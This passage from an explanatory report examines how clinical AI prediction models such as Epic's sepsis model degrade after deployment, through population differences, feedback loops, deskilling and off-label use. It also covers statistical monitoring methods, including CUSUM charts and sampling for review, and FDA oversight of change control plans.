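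Different patients explain only part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed most of it to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under the definitions it used.

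Later studies give clearer evidence that performance depends on the patient population. Across nine hospitals in one network, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% in two county emergency departments.

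Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the alert threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

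| Health system | AUC | Score that detects 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The update was an improvement, but one hospital's results would still be a poor guide to another's. A threshold that worked at Emory would have missed many more patients at Michigan. The last column also matters because the software can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan drops from 60% to about 42%. All four health systems trained the software locally before using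 it, so the study gives no information about hospitals that skip that step.

Many hospitals did not install the update to the Epic Sepsis Model. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. TechTarget reported that a review of independent tests up to that month found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the model. A change control plan can let a maker release a better model quickly, but hospitals may keep using the old one.

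### Inputs keep their meaning

Many inputs in a medical record reflect what staff did as well as the patient's condition. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before septic patients had received treatments or medical tests. Such a model's scores depend on local practice, so if a hospital told its doctors to wait for test results before ordering antibiotics, the same patient would get a lower score at the same stage of illness.

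New equipment can have a similar effect. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists updates to medical devices among the causes of data shifts, along with new clinical guidelines and administrative changes. If the hospital buys blood oxygen sensors that read two points lower than the old ones, the alarm will sound more often, although the patients are no sicker. The maker's change control plan may cover new sensors that the maker intends to support, but the maker may never learn that the hospital has bought them.

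Changes in coding affect the recorded outcome as well as the inputs. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* simulated how several models would have performed over time in different hospitals. Calibration shifted for the models that predicted delirium and sepsis, which the researchers identified from discharge codes. They contrasted these with a model for acute kidney injury, which they identified from laboratory values. They suspect changes in coding practice caused the shifts, since a hospital can change its codes overnight, unlike the definition of a laboratory value. But they did not investigate the cause, and the three conditions differ in other ways.

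A model can still rank patients well after its probabilities have become inaccurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, unchanged, on patients from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterward. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals.

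The comparison somewhat overstates the model's decline, because its starting error was measured on its training data. Still, a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed that its bed forecasts were off by about seven beds a day. The intensive care alarm could fail in the same way. If its risk estimate for every patient drifted up by ten percentage points, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but many more would cross the alarm threshold.

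Retraining can correct part of this drift. In the bed study, retraining twice a year raised the average AUC to 0.893, and quarterly retraining brought no further gain. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained every week with one that was never retrained. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without any. This modest benefit depended on accurate records of which children the hospital had admitted. Admissions are easy to record, but the software itself can distort the records of many other outcomes.

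### The system does not change the outcomes it predicts

Suppose the alarm flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would become unstable without treatment. Its positive predictive value is 30%. If staff treat all 1,000 and the treatment prevents half of the emergencies, only 150 patients become unstable, and the apparent positive predictive value falls to 15%. It falls even though the model has not changed and its warnings led to treatment that prevented 150 emergencies.

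If the maker then retrains the model on these records, it will estimate a 15% risk for patients like these. If the alarm sounds only above 20%, it won't sound for them. Staff will no longer treat them early, and 300 of the next 1,000 will become unstable. Retraining again would restore the alarm, and the cycle could repeat.

The tests in a change control plan might not stop the bad version, because the test records have the same flaw. On those records, a version that ignores these patients appears to avoid 850 false alarms and miss 150 emergencies. Without early treatment, it would miss 300 emergencies and avoid only 700 false alarms.

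Greater autonomy makes the distortion worse. If a nurse decides which alarms to act on and treats half of the flagged patients, that would prevent 75 emergencies, and the alarm's apparent positive predictive value would be 22.5%. If the hospital later lets the software start treatment for every flagged patient, the apparent value falls to 15%. A rule that returns the alarm to an earlier stage when this value drops below 20% would then do so because treatment had prevented more emergencies.

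Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They tested a model retrained after use, a new model built after another was already in use, and two models running at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the models predicted acute kidney injury and death, and in the simulation a model could impair both its own later performance and that of other models.

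Two models can interfere with each other even if they were developed independently. A warning about kidney injury may lead to treatment that also prevents some deaths, and a separate model that predicts death will then overestimate the risk. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommended that health systems track every patient affected by a prediction. The simulation is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the size of the effect, which depends on how often clinicians act on a prediction and how well the treatment works.

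Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if somebody had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the case may then count as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues considered a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates had not risen after the hospitals installed the new version. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may have had the same bias.

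#### Accurate models that cause harm

The errors are most dangerous when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a hypothetical medical center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumors grow more slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would have benefited and continues to treat those who don't.

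Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everybody received radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumors still survive, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumors do. Twenty more people have died, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups.

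Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this can happen in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and before it arrived, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Whether a change in the AUC is good or bad news then depends on the treatment policy:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
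| Everybody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |

The intensive care alarm is closest to the first row because it leads to earlier treatment for high-risk patients. If nothing else changed, a falling AUC would mean that the treatment was working. In a real hospital, it could also mean that the model performs poorly on new patients, and we can't tell the two apart from the AUC alone.

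Calibration is no safer as a sole measure. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment has not improved any treatment decision. If the alarm predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, and 30% of them still become unstable after staff act on the warning, the staff's action made no difference. A plan that requires calibration to stay constant would therefore reject an alarm that prevents emergencies.

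These results prove that a harmful model can have good accuracy, but not that this happens often. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model is deployed, and models use many features. In numerical experiments, however, harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a plausible example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure have less than a 10% chance of survival, and the hospital therefore stops offering them ECMO, more of them will die. The hospital will also never learn whether improved machines could have saved them.

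The 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, also titled *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, argued that the FDA's principles on change control plans focus mostly on predictive performance and so would not catch this kind of harm. It recommended tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes too. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other things change at the same time. The strongest evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and not to others. Such a trial would also help the alarm's maker, because the patients without the alarm would provide the data the model needs to learn what happens when no warning is given.

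### The human fallback keeps its skill

Staged autonomy relies on people to take over when software fails, but people who rarely do a task may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The 95% confidence interval for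 the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A decline of this size would matter because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected detection. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection, but three months is a short time, and the results came from one country.

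A newer trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimeters.

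| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before the period with AI to after it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI help, but the experienced doctors did not, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

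The two studies also differed in how the doctors were using AI. The Polish doctors used it for some patients and worked without it for others in the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that abandons AI, but less so for one that needs its staff to cope during a breakdown. If the alarm fails for one night, the hospital's nurses will be in the same position as the Polish doctors, working without software they are used to.

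Colonoscopy software assists a doctor who still performs the examination, whereas systems that act alone leave people with far less practice. The last phase of Utah's program with Doctronic, for example, allows physicians to review only 5% of prescription renewals, so they no longer make the other 95% of those decisions. The colonoscopy studies don't measure how much skill people lose under those conditions, and the loss could be larger.

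A hospital could protect against this by regularly scheduling work without the software and comparing the results with a baseline from before the hospital adopted it. But small declines are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted procedures in each period. Hospitals would probably have to pool their results or use simulated cases with known answers.

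### Use stays within the tested purpose

Routine care often includes patients whom a device's tests left out. In the Norwegian trial, 13% of the colonoscopies were for inflammatory bowel disease, and the share was about a quarter among the less experienced doctors in the first two phases. Other studies have excluded such patients. Precancerous changes can look different in an inflamed bowel, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software's training data may not have prepared it to detect them. The trial deliberately followed the doctors' usual practice, so using the device on these patients was not misuse. Good average results could conceal poor detection in this group.

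Staff can also start to rely on a correct prediction for a decision it doesn't suit. Researchers usually test sepsis software on whole hospital stays, checking whether the score ever crossed the threshold in a patient who later developed sepsis. But a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether to act now. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model both ways and found an AUC of 0.86 for hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions.

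The four-hospital test found a similar gap. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point during their stay, but only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. The alert might be reliable enough to put a patient on a watch list but far too unreliable to justify starting a drug. If a hospital approves it for the watch list and doctors gradually begin to order antibiotics whenever it sounds, the original test no longer supports that use.

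Software can gain autonomy in the same informal way. Suppose the rules require a nurse to examine the patient before she pages the emergency team. After several months with few mistakes, she may begin to page the team as soon as the alarm sounds. The alarm is still officially at a supervised stage, but nobody checks it, so it has reached the next stage without passing the gate. Automation bias makes this likely, especially on a busy ward. The hospital would notice if it recorded the time between each alarm and the page, because a page sent within five seconds leaves no time to examine the patient.

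### Commitments to make before approval

A regulator or hospital can ask for protection against each of these failures before the alarm goes into use. Telling a real decline from chance variation is a separate problem, but it requires data that someone has agreed in advance to collect.

| Assumption | Early sign that it is failing | Commitment that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New patients resemble the test patients | The alarm rate or sensitivity at a new hospital falls outside the range at the test sites | A shadow deployment at each hospital, with a minimum number of real emergencies |
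| Inputs keep their meaning | Predicted and actual numbers of emergencies diverge, often soon after a change in equipment or coding | The hospital tells the maker before such changes, and the maker rechecks calibration against outcomes that don't depend on billing codes |
| The system does not change the outcomes it predicts | Positive predictive value falls as more flagged patients get treatment, or outcomes worsen in a group that gets less | A log of every alarm and the treatment that followed, outcome targets for each group, and a comparison with clinicians who don't have the alarm |
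| The human fallback keeps its skill | Staff detect fewer emergencies without the alarm than they did before its introduction | A baseline measured before launch, and regular shifts or simulated cases without the alarm |
| Use stays within the tested purpose | Alarms come from untested wards or patient groups, or nurses respond too fast to have checked | A list of permitted patients and actions, records of actual use, and a new stage gate for any addition |

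## How can monitoring tell that performance has fallen?

Suppose the intensive care software now pages the emergency team by itself, and 5% of its decisions on whether to page are wrong. One month, reviewers check 50 cases and find four errors, or 8%. The software may have become worse, but even if its error rate were still 5%, about one in four such samples would contain at least four errors. If the hospital reacts to every such month, it will keep interrupting software that is working well, but waiting for certainty may leave bad software in use.

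### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The hospital can monitor the software's input data, the scores and pages it produces, and what happened to the patients. Inputs and outputs are available within seconds for every patient, but only verified outcomes show whether the software was right.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate statistical tests. One checks whether patients' data follow the same distribution as before release, and the other checks whether performance has fallen by more than a preset margin.

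A change in inputs can be harmless. If the hospital starts to admit younger patients, the software may be just as accurate for them. Larger samples also make a test more likely to flag changes too small for any clinician to care about. With 100,000 patients in each period, it will easily detect a half-year change in average age. Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, as happens with concept drift.

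Changes in the model's outputs are similarly ambiguous. If the number of pages doubles, the patients may be sicker, a sensor may be faulty, or the model may have become less accurate. Counting pages is still useful for quickly detecting crude failures, such as a lost connection to the laboratory system, but it won't show that the software is paging for the wrong patients if it does so at the usual rate.

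Comparing predictions with outcomes shows whether performance has fallen, but outcomes often arrive late. A prediction of readmission within 30 days can't be verified until the 30 days are over. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes reliable labels, such as a clinician's chart review or a pathology result, as costly and slow to obtain. Some labels are never obtained at all. For example, if retinal screening software clears a patient, nobody orders the specialist examination that might have revealed a missed case.

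One shortcut is to use a substitute label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a project in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff then inspect the disagreements. This is much less work than having experts reread every image, but the language model also makes mistakes. And if the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing the report, the label isn't independent of that prediction.

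### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence case by case, so that many small signs of decline can together trigger a signal. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate, *p*₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, *p*₁. After each reviewed case, it updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

If the decision was wrong, the weight *w*ₜ is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀). If it was right, the weight is ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. Each weight measures how much better the higher error rate, *p*₁, explains the case than the lower rate, *p*₀. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good performance does not build up a negative total that would hide a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches a chosen alarm level.

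If the acceptable error rate is 5% and the monitor is meant to detect a rate of 10%, each error adds 0.693 to the total and each correct decision subtracts 0.054. About 13 correct decisions therefore cancel one error. Starting from a total of zero, six errors in a row would trigger an alarm set at 4.

While the true error rate is 5%, the amounts subtracted for correct decisions outweigh the amounts added for errors, and the total stays near zero. If the rate rises to 10%, the total gains an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.021, per case, so it takes roughly 190 reviewed cases to reach 4. This estimate is slightly high because it ignores the floor at zero.

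A lower alarm level detects the decline sooner but causes more false alarms. Approximate averages for this chart are:

| Alarm level | Reviewed cases to detect a rise to 10% | Reviewed cases between false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 190 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 240 | 11,000 |

Raising the level from 4 to 5 delays detection by about 50 reviewed cases and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. The hospital can tolerate a false alarm every few months if a signal leads to an afternoon's investigation, but a higher level makes sense if a signal shuts down the service.

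The chart also depends on an accurate starting rate and accurate labels. This chart climbs on average when the measured error rate exceeds about 7.2%. Suppose the hospital uses substitute labels, and 3% of them are wrong at random. Software with a true error rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 7.7%, and the chart would eventually signal even though the software had not changed. The hospital can avoid this by measuring the starting rate with the same kind of labels it will use later, provided their quality stays constant.

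### Less review means slower detection

When a nurse has to approve every page, she also labels every case. If the hospital removes that step to save her time, it also loses the labels used in the chart.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions a year. With full review, the hospital would detect a doubling of the error rate in about a week, after collecting 190 labels and finding about 19 errors. If reviewers check a random 5% of decisions, detection takes about 3,900 decisions, or 20 weeks, and the software makes about 390 errors in that time. The last phase of Utah's program with Doctronic would have the same problem.

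Detecting a fall in performance takes much longer for small groups. If one patient in ten has a pacemaker, a 5% sample contains only about 50 of these patients' cases a year, and a separate chart for them would take nearly four years to detect a doubling. Reviewing half of all decisions about patients with pacemakers would cut this to 20 weeks, but would require about 450 extra reviews a year.

A hospital that reduces review should also reconsider its alarm level. At level 4, a 5% sample produces a false alarm only about once in seven or eight years, which is rarer than necessary. Level 3 would shorten detection from 20 weeks to 15 and still produce a false alarm only every two or three years. The hospital could also review a larger sample after each new stage or update, when it knows least about how the software behaves, and then reduce the sample gradually. With a 20% sample, detection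 would take about five weeks.

### Three ways to replace the missing labels

The simplest replacement is a random audit of finished cases. Another is shadow review, which is blinded review of live cases. The hospital can also hide the software's recommendations for randomly chosen patients, who then receive ordinary care.

| Method | Main cost | Ethical difficulty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
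| Random audit | Clinician time to review each sampled record | Small, because care doesn't change | Can't show what would have happened without treatment |
| Shadow review | A full clinical assessment of each sampled patient, in real time | A clinician who spots a dangerous error has to intervene | Covers few cases, and clinicians make errors too |
| Withheld recommendations | Little staff time, but some patients lose a benefit | Patients may come to harm | Hard to justify once the software has proved useful |

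Random audits should be the default because they are cheap and safe. But reviewers then spend most of their effort on easy cases, so they could sample doubtful cases more heavily. For example, they might check 20% of decisions with a score near the paging threshold and 2% of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, they would count each error near the threshold as five and every other error as 50. This usually gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of work, although a single unexpected error in the rarely sampled group can change the estimate a lot.

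Withholding recommendations lets a hospital measure how many flagged patients would have become unstable without the software, which the other two methods can't do. But it can harm those patients. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients would become unstable under ordinary care, and early treatment prevents half of those emergencies. Hiding the output for 100 flagged patients would then lead to about 15 avoidable emergencies, and the hospital would learn that the risk under ordinary care was probably between 22% and 40%.

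Withholding the software from patients it might help is hard to justify when the resulting estimate is fairly rough. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* warns that ethical, regulatory, clinical or operational concerns can rule out untreated comparison groups. Withholding is easier to justify during a randomized trial, before anyone knows whether the software helps. Later, the hospital could withhold it only from patients just above the threshold, who have less to lose, but would then learn little about those at highest risk.

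### When treatment hides the errors

When treatment prevents an emergency that the software predicted, the prediction is counted as a false positive. This lowers the software's apparent positive predictive value, so a CUSUM chart of that value could signal a decline when the software is helping to prevent more emergencies.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposed monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, since such treatment could not have altered their outcomes. These patients are not typical, because clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. The method therefore checks whether untreated patients with the same predicted risk still have the same rate of bad outcomes as before, rather than tracking average accuracy.

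This method is valid if clinicians decide whom to treat using only the predicted risk and other recorded information. Untreated patients with a 20% score then represent all patients with that score. It also works if clinicians use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose nurses treat the patients who look worst, so that only 15% of untreated patients with a 20% score become unstable. If that figure rises to 25% and the nurses' habits have not changed, the underlying risk has risen by ten percentage points.

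The chart adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes from every possible starting date and uses the largest total. To set its alarm level, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes in which nothing has changed. The researchers tested the method in simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10%:

- The false alarm rate was too high when they had little initial data, but approached 10% as the initial data set grew.
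- For a model that kept retraining in a stable population, the rate was about 10% with a simple regression model and 19% with a more complex one whose probabilities were less reliable.
- After a large shift in patients' risk, retraining delayed the median signal by 80 observations. After a small shift, the chart signaled in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model.
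- If the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, and clinicians treated nearly everyone whom the model placed above 50%, detection took much longer because few of the affected patients remained untreated.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on 2,434 surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on older records to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then replayed the later ones as if the model were in use from December 2019. The chart signaled in late 2020 and suggested the change had begun in May. The cause could have been a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, or the virus itself. When they retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for this and 60% for monitoring, the chart detected no decline in calibration.

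The result is encouraging, but the hospital would have used an outdated model for about half a year before the chart signaled a change. The chart also had a 20% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers had to assume that the predicted risk captured everything relevant to the treatment decision. The method also assumes that outcomes are available immediately. Nausea appears soon after surgery, but slower outcomes would add to the delay.

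*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a later simulation that compared several ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could respond to a high score by scheduling a follow-up appointment. Feng and colleagues tested three criteria: average predictive values, predictive values within chosen subgroups, and whether the model was overconfident for any subgroup. They tested each criterion on data from ordinary care and on data in which chance influenced who got an appointment. They also included a naive chart that ignored the effect of the appointments.

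The naive chart was the fastest to detect a decline when risk rose in the whole population, partly because it had already been counting successful appointments as errors before performance fell. In other situations, it was among the slowest. Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect a decline.

Randomization had limited benefit. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because it left fewer of those patients to observe. It made little difference to the overconfidence check. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor such a model without randomizing anyone's care, which is a considerable ethical advantage. But it has to assume its records contain every important reason for treatment, which it can't verify from those records.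 A signal is also harder to interpret than a fall in predictive value, because it may come from a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

Greater autonomy makes these methods harder to use. If nurses decide whom to treat, some high-risk patients will remain untreated, and the hospital can use their outcomes to estimate the risk without treatment. It loses that evidence if the software treats every patient above a threshold. The hospital should therefore decide how to collect the evidence before it allows the software to start treatment by itself.

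### What hospitals and makers monitor now

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use. That year, 70.7% had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9% over the same period.

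These figures are self-reported and show little about how good the checks were. The survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had undergone each kind of check, so a hospital that looks at one accuracy figure a year could give the same answer as one that runs weekly charts with written thresholds. Stanford Health Care has gone further, with a monitoring framework that covers system integrity, performance and impact, according to *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*.

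Makers seem to have started out with less monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. That figure is old, and a company without a public plan may still monitor its tools.

### What adverse-event reports miss

US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a data set of 823 AI devices.

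Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but in its table the four largest product categories accounted for only 82%. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none. The makers of the two products may report more diligently or sell more units, so the counts don't show that these products are unusually dangerous.

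The location of the event was also missing from every report, and the date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. In both reports classified as deaths, the family did not attribute the death to the device.

Even complete reports would be a poor way to detect declining accuracy. If the intensive care software misses 10% of emergencies instead of 5%, each missed patient looks like an ordinary clinical failure because nothing has visibly broken. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* adds that underreporting makes it impossible to calculate from MAUDE how common any type of event is. A hospital therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that its software works.

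Recalls show how much the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, after a median of 458 days. The search found no problem report in either source for 22 of the 43. It relied on device and maker names, so it may have missed some reports, but a warning system with no reports for about half of recalled devices is still weak.

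Combining the sources helped because the European notices flagged 25 devices that had no matching report in MAUDE, and seven of those were recalled. The link between notices and recalls is partly circular, because a safety notice may announce the same correction as a recall. Among recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device (12 devices), software operation (11) and incorrect output (ten). A hospital that monitors only the model's accuracy could miss the problems with use.

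### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers evaluate many devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in a changing environment. The agency asked about methods that hospitals and companies already use at scale. Its questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for closer evaluation, the influence of users, and practical obstacles such as privacy.

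The comment period ended on December 1, 2025. The document was neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules, and the FDA does not appear to have issued monitoring guidance based on the answers. In August 2026, it again requested views on monitoring after release, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also a guidance priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

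According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for relying more on monitoring afterward. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but the exchange is fair only if monitoring detects a decline quickly. Present evidence gives little reason to assume that it will. Many hospitals do not monitor their models after installation, and adverse-event reports did not indicate a problem for about half of the recalled devices. The FDA would need to make earlier approval conditional on specific monitoring commitments.

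### What a usable commitment states

A promise to "monitor performance regularly" commits nobody to anything. For the software that pages the emergency team, with 10,000 decisions a year, a usable commitment might read:

| Element | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of decisions on paging that a clinician judges wrong without having seen the software's answer |
| Sample | A random 10% of all decisions, or about 19 a week, plus half of the decisions about patients with pacemakers, on a separate chart |
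| Threshold | A CUSUM chart for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, with an alarm level of 4 |
| Deadline | Reviewers label each case within seven days, and the hospital acts within 24 hours of a signal |
| Responsible person | A named intensive care physician with a deputy, neither of whom works for the maker |
| Action | A nurse again approves every page until the physician has found the cause and a new test shows that the error rate is acceptable |

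Anyone can calculate from these numbers that the main chart would detect a doubling of errors after about 1,900 decisions, or ten weeks, plus up to a week for labeling. It would produce a false alarm about once every four years. If the hospital considers ten weeks too long, it has to pay for more reviews or accept more false alarms.

The action taken when a threshold is crossed matters as much as the threshold. Returning the system to an earlier stage, as California can require of driverless cars, protects patients while someone investigates. It also restores full review, so the hospital would have about 190 new labels within a week and could soon tell whether the signal was false.

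The commitment should also cover missing data, because a chart that receives no labels never signals. If reviewers fall behind and label fewer than 15 cases a week for two weeks in a row, the nurse should resume approving every page, just as she would after a signal.

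## Can the scheme cover generative models and agents in medicine?

The intensive care software either pages the emergency team or doesn't, so a reviewer can mark each decision right or wrong. A chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms is much harder to check. Patients can ask it anything, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. It also usually runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built and can change.

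A predetermined change control plan works if the maker can state what its device is for, list the changes it intends to make and decide when to make them. Generative AI makes all three harder.

### What breaks in a change control plan

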